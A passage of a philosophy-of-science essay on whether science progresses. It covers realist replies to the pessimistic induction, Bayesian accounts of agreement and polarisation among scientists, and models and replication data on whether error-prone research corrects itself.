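Many realists, following Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, answer all three arguments by dividing past theories into parts. They say that the parts responsible for a theory's success were roughly true, and that later scientists kept these and discarded only parts that had not contributed to that success.

Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound fits this well. He used caloric in his reasoning, but he needed only the assumption that air heats up when compressed quickly, which we still believe. The bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow fits too. The centre is equally far from every point on the rim, so waves that bend round the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another, whether or not they travel through a medium.

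Phlogiston is a harder case for realists. Priestley thought that inflammable air was rich in phlogiston, and he predicted that a calx heated in it would absorb the phlogiston and become metal. Chemists now say that the air was hydrogen and that it removed oxygen from the calx. A realist can say that Priestley needed to assume only that heating a calx in inflammable air reverses the effect of burning. But that assumption is so close to the prediction that it hardly explains why the prediction succeeded.

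Peter Vickers and Mario Alai have defended a rule permitting this type of trimming, under which a hypothesis earns no credit if it helped only by implying something weaker that would have been enough. Vickers worries that the trimming may leave only a theory's equations, since a prediction may need nothing more. Henri Poincaré was content with equations alone. He held in 1900 that Fresnel's equations express real relations between things whose nature we can never know. Laudan thought this too little for realists, because they claim to know what the world contains, and no present theory gives a density for the ether.

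The case of caloric is also disputed. Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argues against Psillos that beliefs about the fluid itself, which later scientists rejected, were central to the theory's successes.

Stanford adds that realists use present theories to decide both which parts of a past theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two lists are bound to match. Psillos replies that we can often find the source of a success without looking at what came later. For example, astronomers before Einstein had calculated that the pull of the other planets turns Mercury's orbit by about 531 seconds of arc per century, and they knew that this result came from Newton's law of attraction. Einstein's theory yields that law as an approximation and also accounts for the remaining 43 seconds, which Newton's followers could not explain.

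This answer works well for Newton's law, but it helps less with predicting which parts of current theories will last. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, and he would not have called it the idle part of his theory. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science*, a paper on this problem, concedes that realists cannot identify the essential parts in advance, and that we have some completely true beliefs but don't know which they are. So realists who rely on retained parts can explain why Laplace and Fresnel succeeded, but they cannot say which beliefs in today's physics will last.

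### Fahrbach on the growth of science

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, argues that pessimists have been looking at the wrong period. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. If research doubles every *d* years, the share of all research ever done that falls in the last *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*)

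With *d* = 20, about 87 per cent of all scientific work up to 2009 dates from after 1950, and 96 per cent from after 1915. Fahrbach uses the more cautious figures of 80 and 95 per cent. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so they all come from the first 5 per cent of scientific work.

Fahrbach also projects the old rate of change forward. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. By his count they now publish over 6 million a year, so at the old rate we should see a revolution every couple of months. (Other estimates for the same period are nearer 2 million a year, which would still mean two or three revolutions a year.) But he says the most successful theories have hardly changed. His examples include evolution, the periodic table, the role of bacteria and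 viruses in infectious disease, and the claim that sound consists of waves in air.

Brad Wray objects that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. By Fahrbach's formula, if research output doubles every 20 years, 80 per cent of all research at any time is less than about 46 years old. A physicist in 1900 could have pointed out that scientists had done four-fifths of their work since 1854 and had believed in the ether throughout that period, yet most physicists gave up the ether within a few decades.

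In a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach answers that the physicist of 1900 would have been arguing from much weaker evidence. He argues that present theories have passed far more tests, and far more varied ones, than any refuted theory. This is plausible for the periodic table, which chemists implicitly test in every reaction. But his argument then depends on the quality of the tests, and the number of articles is only a rough guide to that quality. Florian Müller points out that later research may add less per article, because scientists usually find basic results first.

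Geology is a problem for Fahrbach. Laudan noted, outside his list, that geologists had great success between about 1920 and 1960 with theories in which the continents do not move sideways. They abandoned those theories in the 1960s, well inside the period that Fahrbach calls stable. Fahrbach allows for one or two exceptions, and he could also deny that these theories were ever among the best. To deny that, he would need a way to identify the best theories without knowing which ones survived, and he admits that he has only an intuitive notion of success.

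He also leaves fundamental physics, where Stanford's argument is most worrying, off his list, saying that it needs separate treatment. And some of the claims on the list are modest. Laplace already knew that sound consists of waves in air, though he was wrong about heat.

### Vickers on claims that will last

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes a test that a person can apply without weighing the evidence for a theory. The test counts a claim as secure if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says scientists have never overturned a claim that met these conditions, "despite enormous opportunity".

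The theory that the continents are fixed seems to support Vickers. Most American geologists rejected continental drift in the 1940s, but Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain defended it, so there was no international consensus. The ether is a harder case for him. Physicists in 1890 may well have agreed almost unanimously that it existed, and Vickers can exclude it mainly because they were few, and mostly European men. Hardly any community before the twentieth century would meet his conditions, so his perfect record covers a short period.

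If 300 independent claims have met Vickers's conditions and scientists have overturned none, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But if we have watched those claims for only 60 years on average, this is the rate of failure within 60 years, and the nineteenth-century belief in an optical ether lasted longer than that. To conclude that a claim will never be overturned, Vickers also needs a reason to think that a diverse community would not agree so widely unless the claim were true.

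The evidence for claims such as "bacteria cause cholera" is a simpler reason to be confident in them. A pessimist who ignores that evidence and judges only by science's overall record is like an insurer who charges every driver the same premium. The record still matters, and Dellsén thinks a bad enough record can leave scientists unjustified in believing their latest theory. But it should count for more when the new theory rests on the same sort of evidence as the theories that failed.

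### What the record implies about progress

People who appeal to past errors may have any of three conclusions in mind:

- Present theories are not wholly true.
- Present theories are not even approximately true.
- Later theories are no better than earlier ones.

The evidence that some present theories are not wholly true is very strong, and some of it does not come from the history of science. Lyons points out that general relativity and quantum field theory contradict each other, so at least one of them is false as it stands. Together they also predict a value for the energy of empty space that is too large by about 120 orders of magnitude. But this does not threaten progress. In 1981, William Newton-Smith accepted that scientists would probably find any theory to be false within 200 years, but still held that theories were getting nearer the truth, because he thought their increasing success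 in prediction would otherwise be a mystery.

It is much harder to show that present theories are not even approximately true. Pessimists have a reasonable case in fundamental physics, where scientists have several times changed their minds about what the world is made of, but a poor one for the periodic table. Even if they were right about every theory, science could still have progressed. Ptolemy thought the sun was about 8 million kilometres away, and Kepler put it at roughly 22 million. The true distance is about 150 million, so neither estimate was approximately true, but Kepler's was closer.

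Past errors count against progress only if they show that later theories are no better than earlier ones, and a list of false theories cannot show this. We call the caloric theory false because we now have good evidence for a different account of heat, as the motion of molecules. Someone who thinks that this account is no better supported than the caloric theory, and no nearer the truth, no longer has that reason for putting caloric on the list. Laudan himself relies on present theories when he lists past ones whose terms "we now believe" refer to nothing.

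A pessimist may reply that he adopts the realist's standard only to show that it creates problems for realism. On Psillos's reading, Laudan argues that if present theories are true, then many successful past theories were false, so success is a poor guide to truth. This is a fair way to attack an argument for realism, but it cannot establish that science has made no progress, because the pessimist has accepted the standard only for the sake of argument.

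Lyons does not need the later standard. If the caloric theory and the molecular theory are both successful but too different for both to be approximately true, then at least one successful theory is badly wrong, and he need not say which. But because this argument leaves open which theory is wrong, he cannot use it to conclude that neither is better.

Scientists can also learn that a theory is false before they have a replacement, when it fails a test that its own supporters accept. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on, which was hard to explain if the metal held a limited stock of caloric. Such a failure doesn't guarantee that the next theory will be better, and Laudan gives examples of new theories that could not explain things their predecessors had explained. Showing progress requires comparing the two theories directly, as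 Einstein did when he recovered the 531 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory gave for the shift in Mercury's orbit and added the missing 43.

Laudan, who measured scientific progress by solved problems, never thought his list counted against it. He could treat Laplace's calculation as an advance while denying that it gave anyone a reason to believe in caloric.

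## Whether evidence brings disagreeing scientists together

Many physicists continued to believe in caloric for decades after Rumford's cannon-boring experiments. A relativist might say that the two sides had no neutral standard for settling the matter, while a fallibilist might expect the evidence to win people over eventually. Bayesians have a precise account of how it could. They think that rational people hold beliefs to some degree, which can be written as a probability, and revise these probabilities by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in.

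### When researchers read the evidence the same way

The rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Someone who gives a hypothesis *H* a probability of 0.9 gives it odds of 9 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. If a result is three times as probable when *H* is false, the ratio is 1/3, or 3 to 1 against *H*.

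Suppose two researchers give a hypothesis *H* probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and then see five independent results, each three times as likely if *H* is false as if it is true. Each result divides both researchers' odds on *H* by 3, so the five together divide them by 243.

| Results seen | First researcher | Second researcher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.036 | 0.714 |
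| 2 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.0005 | 0.035 |

This is a problem for the argument that uncertainty leads to relativism. According to that argument, people who lack certainty can rank two theories only by a standard that holds independently of any epistemic system. These researchers are never certain, yet both come to think that *H* is very probably false. They only needed to agree that each result counted 3 to 1 against *H*, and they could do so whether or not anyone else must accept that standard.

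The two researchers still disagree more than the last row suggests. Each result multiplied both their odds by the same number, so the first researcher's odds are still 81 times the second's. If *H* is the hypothesis that a bridge will collapse, one now puts the risk at 1 in 28 and the other at 1 in 2,188, and they may well disagree about whether to open it. Their probabilities converge this much only if the results are independent. Five readings from one faulty instrument might provide no more evidence than a single result, which would leave a gap of 0.71 between the two probabilities.

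### When they read it in opposite ways

Suppose two chemists want to know whether a pond is acid or alkaline, and both start with a probability of 0.5 that it is acid. Their indicator dye has lost its label. One chemist thinks the dye turns yellow in acid, while her colleague thinks it turns yellow in alkali. The water is murky, so the dye shows the right colour only three times out of four. They test five samples and all five turn yellow. For her, each sample counts 3 to 1 in favour of acid, and for him it counts 3 to 1 against. She ends with a probability of 0.996 that the pond is acid, and he ends with 0.004.

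They started in perfect agreement, saw the same five samples and followed the same rule, yet ended in almost total disagreement. This is a mathematical version of the relativist's point that evidence brings people together only if they share some standard for interpreting it.

More samples from the pond will not settle the disagreement between the two scientists, because both expect the next sample to turn yellow. She thinks the pond is acid, and he thinks it is alkaline. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives a simpler example of hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate. Someone who sees only the results of coin tosses may work out whether the coin favours heads or tails, but will never learn whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

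The chemists can also test the dye in vinegar. Suppose each allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about the dye, which changes their probabilities that the pond is acid only to 0.995 and 0.005. Suppose also that the dye shows the correct colour in clear vinegar 99 times out of 100. If it turns yellow three times running, his odds go from 999 to 1 in favour of his view of the dye to about 971 to 1 against it. His probability that the pond is acid then rises from 0.005 to 0.995.

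This works only because both chemists accept that vinegar is an acid. If one of them doubted that too, they would need a further test. A relativist can point to disputes in which people also disagreed about the tests, such as the one over Galileo's telescope. But to show that evidence could never settle a dispute, the relativist has to show that the two sides share no useful test, not just that they disagree about one reading.

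Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a shared piece of evidence drives two people further apart exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who starts with the lower probability and above 1 for the person who starts with the higher one. In their example, two polling experts put a party's chance of winning an election at 0.42 and 0.58. When they learn who won each party's primary, their estimates move to 0.33 and 0.67. They move apart without either reasoning badly, because one thinks the party has picked the weaker of its two candidates and the other thinks it has picked the strongest candidate in the race.

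Psychologists have seen people move apart in this way. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. Lee Ross, one of those colleagues, wrote with Craig Anderson in 1982 that no acceptable method of weighing evidence could produce this behaviour. Nielsen and Stewart show that Bayes's rule can produce it, though this does not show that the people in the experiment were reasoning well.

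### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, two people who keep seeing the same evidence will expect to agree in the end. Let P and Q be their probabilities, and let *E*ₙ be the first *n* observations. The distance between them is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event *A*:

*d*ₙ = sup | P(*A* | *E*ₙ) − Q(*A* | *E*ₙ) |

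where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the largest values, over all events. If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then

P(*d*ₙ → 0 as *n* → ∞) = 1

If the second person rules out nothing that the first allows, the first gives probability 1 to their opinions merging completely. If neither rules out anything the other allows, both give that merging probability 1. The observations must also be of a kind that would eventually settle every question at issue, so the theorem does not guarantee agreement between chemists who test only the pond.

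Shared evidence can be slow to bring opinions together. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from a project that teaches computational economics, simulates two people watching the same coin, which lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts by expecting heads about 11 per cent of the time and the other about 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the distance between their opinions as a whole is still 0.23, down from 0.99. By the lecture's approximation, that distance is 5.85/√*n* after *n* tosses, so reducing it to 0.05 would take almost 14,000 tosses.

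Whether merging happens at all can depend on a small difference in what people rule out. Suppose a statistician gives a probability of 0.3 to a coin's being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.7 smoothly over all possible biases. Her colleague spreads his whole probability smoothly, so he gives exact fairness, a single point on the scale, a probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart prove that in such cases a person must expect either complete merging or complete polarisation, in which the distance rises to its maximum of 1. They write her probabilities as a mixture,

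P = *δ*Pᵃ + (1 − *δ*)Pˢ

where Pᵃ allows nothing that Q rules out, and Pˢ gives probability 1 to something that Q rules out. She then gives probability *δ* to merging and 1 − *δ* to polarisation, which here means 0.7 and 0.3. Her colleague, who allows nothing that she rules out, gives probability 1 to merging.

If the coin is fair, she will become almost certain that it is exactly fair, while he will still give that a probability of zero. Yet their predictions for the next toss will become practically identical. Two physicists could similarly agree about every measurement they will ever make and never agree about whether a force weakens with *exactly* the square of the distance. The theorem therefore gives us more reason to expect scientists to agree about predictions than about whether a theory is exactly true.

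Nielsen and Stewart see no reason why rational people must rule out the same things, and they think the theorem assumes a great deal of agreement from the start. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that such agreement helps to define a scientific community, in which case "an account of scientific inference must be relativized to a community", a conclusion relativists would welcome. But people can usually avoid the problem by giving a small probability to their rivals' hypotheses, as a fallibilist has good reason to do anyway. They cannot do this for every conceivable hypothesis, because there may be too many.

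### Belot's charge of overconfidence

The theorem describes what each person expects, and those expectations can be wrong. In QuantEcon's simulation, for example, both observers gave zero probability to the coin landing heads exactly 65 per cent of the time in the long run. The theorem therefore does not cover what they saw, and their opinions merge for a different mathematical reason.

In "Bayesian Orgulity" (the second word is an old one for pride), Belot thinks that such results are an embarrassment to Bayesians. His main target is a related theorem, according to which a Bayesian must assign probability 1 to her opinions converging to the truth. Suppose someone reveals an endless string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, and a Bayesian has to judge whether the whole string is the binary expansion of a rational number, which means that it eventually repeats. Any finite stretch of digits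 fits both answers. The digits could mislead an open-minded Bayesian, meaning one who never makes up her mind irrevocably on finite evidence.

1. Show her a repeating pattern until she thinks that the number is probably rational.
2. Continue with digits from an irrational number until she thinks that it is probably irrational.
3. Go back to a repeating pattern until she changes her mind again, and carry on like this for ever.

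Belot proves that every Bayesian would fail on infinitely many strings, and that an open-minded one would fail on "typical" strings, in the topological sense. He objects that Bayesians must give their own failure a probability of zero, not that they fail, since any other method of guessing has the same weakness. An astronomer might record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre, and wonder whether the record will ever start to repeat. It seems reasonable for her to think that the record might mislead her for ever, but a Bayesian must give that possibility a probability of zero.

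Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018) reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological standard defeats itself because it would require people to hold extreme opinions. For example, the strings in which 1s make up half the digits in the long run are negligible by that standard, yet anyone who thinks a fair coin produced the string should be almost certain that it is one of them. Cisewski and colleagues propose that modest scientists are those who let new facts resolve their disputes.

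Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot asked only that Bayesians be allowed to doubt their own success, not that they be required to treat every typical set as probable. They prefer Adam Elga's 2016 reply, which is to give up countable additivity, the rule that when the possibilities on an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already rejected this rule because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If each ticket has a probability of zero, the sum is zero, although some ticket must win. Without the rule, people can consider the lottery fair and can also give some probability to never reaching the truth.

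*Deceptive Credences* (2020) counters that the probabilities used in this reply are an extreme example of opinions that fail to track the truth, and are odd to call modest. Bayesians must therefore choose between a certainty that looks arrogant and a modesty that may be worse. But the certainty concerns only the infinite long run. A Bayesian can say that she may well still be wrong after a million observations, which is all that most fallibilists want to say. The chemists also needed only a finite amount of evidence, in their case three drops of dye and some vinegar.

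### Whether disagreement stops progress

Some disputes still last for decades. In 2012 the psychologists Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird called it "a small disaster" that rival theories of one kind of reasoning still survived. They thought that if psychologists could not settle on a single theory, 30 years of research had achieved little or nothing.

In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton examine two arguments that disagreement undermines progress. One is that experts who disagree widely are not justified in their views, and that progress requires justification. They reject the second step because a field with a dismal record could still make progress by finally getting something right, as Dellsén has also argued elsewhere.

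The other argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who was worried about progress in his own field. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, the leading view had less than 60 per cent support on 23 of 30 major questions. Chalmers measured progress by how far a field converges on the truth, so a divided field has made little. Dellsén and colleagues reply that progress cannot depend on reaching a particular level of agreement. Suppose a field has a collective answer once 80 per cent of its experts accept it. A rise in support for the true answer from 75 to 85 per cent looks like progress, but so does a rise from 65 to 75 per cent, which stays below the threshold.

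They suggest measuring progress by how close the experts' answers are to the truth on average. If every expert accepts a poor theory and half of them then switch to a better one, the field goes from unanimous to evenly split, but the average rises. The earlier calculations can show the same thing if we measure each researcher's closeness to the truth by the probability they assign to the truth. In all three cases below, *H* is false and five results arrive.

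| Case | Gap before | Gap after | Average probability given to the truth, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.9 and 0.1, same reading | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Both start at 0.5, opposite readings | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Start at 0.9999 and 0.99, same reading | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

In the last case, two researchers who were almost certain of a falsehood see five results that each count 3 to 1 against it. One's confidence falls to 0.98 and the other's to 0.29. They now disagree openly, but both are closer to the truth than before. An outsider who looked only at the size of the gap could easily confuse them with researchers who read the results in opposite ways and, on average, got no closer to the truth. Checking whether both had moved in the same direction would be more informative, although misleading evidence can also move everyone the same way.

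Dellsén and colleagues think disagreement often hides progress like this, because outsiders cannot check the rival answers against the truth and have no consensus to go by. But that is no reason to think there has been no progress.

Disagreement can also block progress. Researchers who spend years on the same dispute have less time for other questions. Dellsén holds that progress consists in giving people information that helps them to understand something. If so, a public dispute, unlike one that experts keep private, can also do harm by leaving readers unsure whom to believe. A good explanation may then be published without helping anyone.

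But Dellsén and colleagues do not recommend agreement for its own sake. They think unanimous support for a completely misguided answer would probably hold a field back more than most disputes do, and they cite work suggesting that disagreement makes people less likely to favour evidence for what they already believe. If both chemists had made the same mistake about the dye, they would have agreed after five samples that the pond was alkaline, and neither would have thought to fetch the vinegar.

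## Whether error-prone research corrects itself

Most defences of scientific progress assume that somebody checks findings and that other scientists act on those checks. Norton expects new evidence to expose the falsehoods that scientists hold at any stage, and George calls science self-correcting. But some checks are much harder than others. Checking an indicator dye in vinegar takes a minute, while repeating a clinical trial can take years and cost millions, and the researcher who does it may struggle to publish the result. Whether Norton and George are right depends on how many new findings are false and what happens to the false ones.

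### How many positive findings are true

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of positive findings that are true. A positive finding is a result that passes a test of statistical significance, usually with a threshold of 0.05. The share depends on three quantities:

- *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test.
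- 1 − *β* is a study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists.
- *α* is the false-positive rate, the chance of a positive result when there is no effect.

The share of positive findings that are true is then

(1 − *β*)*R* / ((1 − *β*)*R* + *α*)

Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so *R* is 0.1. They detect 80 of the true ones with a power of 0.8, and get positive results for 50 of the false ones with a false-positive rate of 0.05. So 80 of their 130 positive findings, about 62 per cent, are true. If an independent team repeats all 130 studies, it should get positive results again for 64 of the true findings and two or three of the false ones. About 96 per cent of the findings that pass both tests are true.

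One replication provides so much evidence because, with a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.8/0.05, or 16. With a power of 0.2, it multiplies them by only 4, so two positive results from such weak studies provide as much evidence as one from a strong study.

Ioannidis also allows for bias, *u*, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. For instance, they might measure several outcomes and mention only the one that worked. The table shows the effects of bias and other complications when *R* is 0.1 and *α* is 0.05.

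| What readers know | Share of such findings that are true |
|---|---|
| One positive study, power 0.8 | 62% |
| The same, plus one successful replication | 96% |
| One positive study, power 0.2 | 29% |
| One positive study, power 0.8, with *u* = 0.1 | 36% |
| The same, plus a successful replication with as much bias | 76% |
| At least one of ten studies was positive, power 0.8 | 20% |
| At least three of ten studies were positive, power 0.8 | 90% |

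The last two rows assume no bias. Ioannidis used calculations like the one for at least one positive study in ten to argue that findings are less reliable in fashionable fields, where many teams look for the same result and readers hear mainly about the successes. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) replied in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, the source of the last row, that a few more positive studies make a finding more reliable, but only if the studies are large enough and researchers report all their results.

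Larger studies do not remove bias. In a later exchange, Ioannidis (2007) considered studies so large that chance errors vanish. The share of reported findings that are true then rises only to *R*/(*R* + *u*), where *R* is the ratio of true to false relationships among those tested and *u* is the share of otherwise negative analyses that are reported as findings because of bias. If *R* and *u* are both 0.1, 50 per cent of reported findings are true.

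In that exchange, two other methodologists, Goodman and Greenland (2007), agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's proof was partly circular. His model lets no study provide more than modest evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, so they argued that it was bound to give findings a low probability of being true. He answered that the probabilities in his own examples range from 0.1 per cent for huge exploratory searches to 85 per cent for large randomised trials. But he had assumed the values of *R* and *u* rather than measuring them, and according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022), critics have called his assumptions pessimistic. We can use his formula to work out what would make most findings false, but not whether they are.

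In one of his examples, geneticists test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia when only ten have one. With a power of 0.6, they would find six of the ten, along with about 5,000 false positives, so only about one finding in a thousand would be true. Real geneticists were having similar trouble. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of 166 reported links between genes and diseases, each studied at least three times, which found that only six had replicated consistently.

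Geneticists responded by pooling their samples and lowering the significance threshold to 0.00000005. At that threshold, Ioannidis's imaginary search would produce a false positive about once in 200 attempts, and 99.9 per cent of its findings would be true if the samples were large enough to keep the power at 0.6. In 2014 an international consortium that had studied about 37,000 patients reported 108 regions of the genome linked to schizophrenia. A field full of false findings corrected itself, but only after geneticists changed how they worked.

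### How false claims become accepted facts

Scientists rarely accept a claim because of one study, so false findings might drop out as evidence accumulates. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a model to test this possibility. In the model, researchers test a single claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers wrongly assume that they see every result, and they update their beliefs by Bayes's rule until they are confident enough to accept the claim as a fact or reject it.

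When tests have a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, each positive result multiplies readers' odds on the claim by 16, and each negative result divides them by 4.75. If the claim is false, a thousand tests give about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals publish all the positive results and one in five of the negative ones, readers see 50 positive and 190 negative results, and their odds fall close to zero. But if journals publish only one in twenty of the negative results, readers see about 48 of them. Each pair of one positive and one negative result raises readers' odds more than threefold, so they become more confident in the false claim as they read more research.

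With these numbers, belief in a false claim tends to grow if journals publish less than about 9 per cent of negative results. Nissen and colleagues compare this threshold with the publication record of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. They published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative and presented another 5 as positive.

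Dubious analysis makes it harder for research to correct itself. If readers think the false-positive rate is 0.05, but researchers try so many analyses that it is really 0.25, journals would have to publish about 59 per cent of negative results to keep belief in false claims from growing.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not always help. When published results favour a false claim on average, a reader who waits for more of them is less likely to reject it because of a chance run of negative results. If the false-positive rate is 0.25 and journals publish less than about 30 per cent of negative results, stricter standards lead readers to accept false claims more often.

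Two readers of the same journals could start with very different views, reason correctly from the same results, and still converge on a falsehood because they share a mistaken belief about what journals leave out. This possibility is a troubling qualification to the theorems about Bayesian agreement.

On the other hand, the model's readers accept nearly all *true* claims, so selective publication adds false facts to the record without keeping many true ones out. Real readers may also be more suspicious. And negative results often become easier to publish once a claim is popular, because they are more surprising. In the 1990s biologists reported that animals with symmetrical bodies were more attractive to mates. The first papers all found strong effects, but later ones increasingly found none. When Nissen and colleagues let the chance of publishing a negative result rise with belief in the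 claim, readers accepted far fewer false claims. They also point out that a false fact eventually conflicts with other facts, and a paper resolving such a conflict is easy to publish even if it refutes something.

### Reproducible results that are not true

Publishing every negative result would still leave some errors in place, because researchers may keep asking the wrong question. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) simulated scientists who never cheat or hide results but are still often wrong.

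Their scientists are looking for the formula that generates some data. There are 14 candidates, which differ in which of three factors they include and in how the factors interact. A formula for crop yield might include rain and fertiliser, for example, and might add that fertiliser works better in wet years. At each step, the program picks a scientist at random, who proposes a formula and compares it with the current consensus on 100 new observations. Whichever formula scores better becomes the consensus. There are four types of scientist:

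- Tess, a theory tester, adds or removes one factor.
- Bo, a boundary tester, only adds interactions to the consensus.
- Mave, a maverick, ignores the consensus and picks any formula at random.
- Rey, a replicator, repeats the previous comparison with new data.

Devezer and colleagues varied the true formula, the amount of noise in the data, the scoring method and the mix of scientists. They ran each of the 90 combinations 100 times, with 11,000 steps per run.

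Across all runs, the replication rate had almost no correlation with how much of the time the true formula was the consensus (−0.02). Communities with higher replication rates also took slightly longer to find the truth (a correlation of 0.26). Communities made up almost entirely of Bos replicated their results nearly perfectly, but they took about 1,600 steps on average to reach the true formula and spent little time there. They kept comparing one false formula with another even further from the truth, and choosing the same one each time. Communities of Maves found the truth fastest, though their results replicated less often. Mixed communities never did worst on any measure.

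Similarly, anyone in 1930 who repeated Hubble's calculation of the universe's expansion rate with the same assumptions about Cepheids would have got about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec again. Baade exposed the error by looking for a different kind of star.

Devezer and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the correlations, which depend on the mix of strategies they chose. True formulas did replicate more often than the average consensus. The simulated scientists also have no memory, so a formula that has won a hundred comparisons can be replaced after losing one, and replications cannot build up support for it as they do in the calculation by Moonesinghe and colleagues. The study shows that a community can have very reproducible results and still be wrong, but it gives no reason to think that replication is useless to people who keep a record of it.

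### What replication projects have found

The largest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers checked papers published in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to repeat studies with new data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises those attempts and two related projects that reanalysed the original data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) reports a separate project that examined papers from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code.

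| Field and sample | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural sciences, 164 papers, 2009–2018 | New data gave a significant result in the same direction | 49% of papers |
| The same fields, 143 papers | The original analysis, repeated, gave at least roughly the same result | 74% of papers |
| The same fields, 100 papers | Other analysts reached the same conclusion from the same data | 74% of analyses |
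| Economics and political science, 110 papers, 2022–2023 | The authors' data and code gave the published result | 85% |
| The same 110 papers | Significant results stayed significant, in the same direction, under a different analysis | 72% |

In the new-data replications, success rates ranged from 42.5 per cent in economics to 63 per cent in education, with psychology at 49 per cent. These differences could easily be due to chance, since there were only 13 education papers. The median effect size was a correlation of 0.10, less than half the 0.25 in the original studies.

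Earlier projects had similar results. The New York Times (2026) reports that psychologists who repeated 100 studies in the early 2010s matched the original results 39 per cent of the time, and that fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments held up when later repeated.

Replication rates depend on how success is defined, so they don't show that half of all findings in these fields are false. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria of success and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, so an effect that proved much bigger than reported counted as a failure. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which uses the original result as evidence of its own reliability.

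The replications were large enough to detect effects of the *reported* size almost every time. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, and a replication can miss a real effect that is much smaller. About 10 per cent of the papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction, far more than chance would produce, so some of the new studies may have differed from the originals in ways that mattered. A successful replication can also mislead, because it can share a flaw with the original study. Tyner and colleagues reach a conclusion that a fallibilist would accept: "The problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence."

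### Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler on progress despite irreproducibility

Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, argue that science can produce reliable results even though many findings fail. Exploratory research is trial and error, and nobody can tell in advance which trials will succeed, so researchers start with small, cheap studies and publish what looks promising. Their colleagues ignore most of it, follow up what seems plausible and important, and drop whatever fails. Only a small share of papers needs to survive this process. The annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience has about 6,000 presentations, so if 10 per cent were valid and important, that one field would produce more than one such result a day.

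Shiffrin and colleagues give examples of this process. In 1986 physicists were sceptical about reports of superconductivity at unexpectedly high temperatures, but accepted them when other laboratories got the same result. Physicists also doubted a 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and dropped it when other laboratories could not confirm it. They conclude that reformers should be careful, since strict rules for exploratory work might prevent discoveries as well as mistakes.

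The weak point is their evidence of progress. They admit that they know of no feasible way to measure it and that their figure of 10 per cent cannot be verified. They rely on a list of successes such as antibiotics, satellite navigation and better weather forecasts. Few of these came from the fields in which researchers have measured replication rates, so the list is little evidence that those fields, such as social psychology, are correcting their errors.

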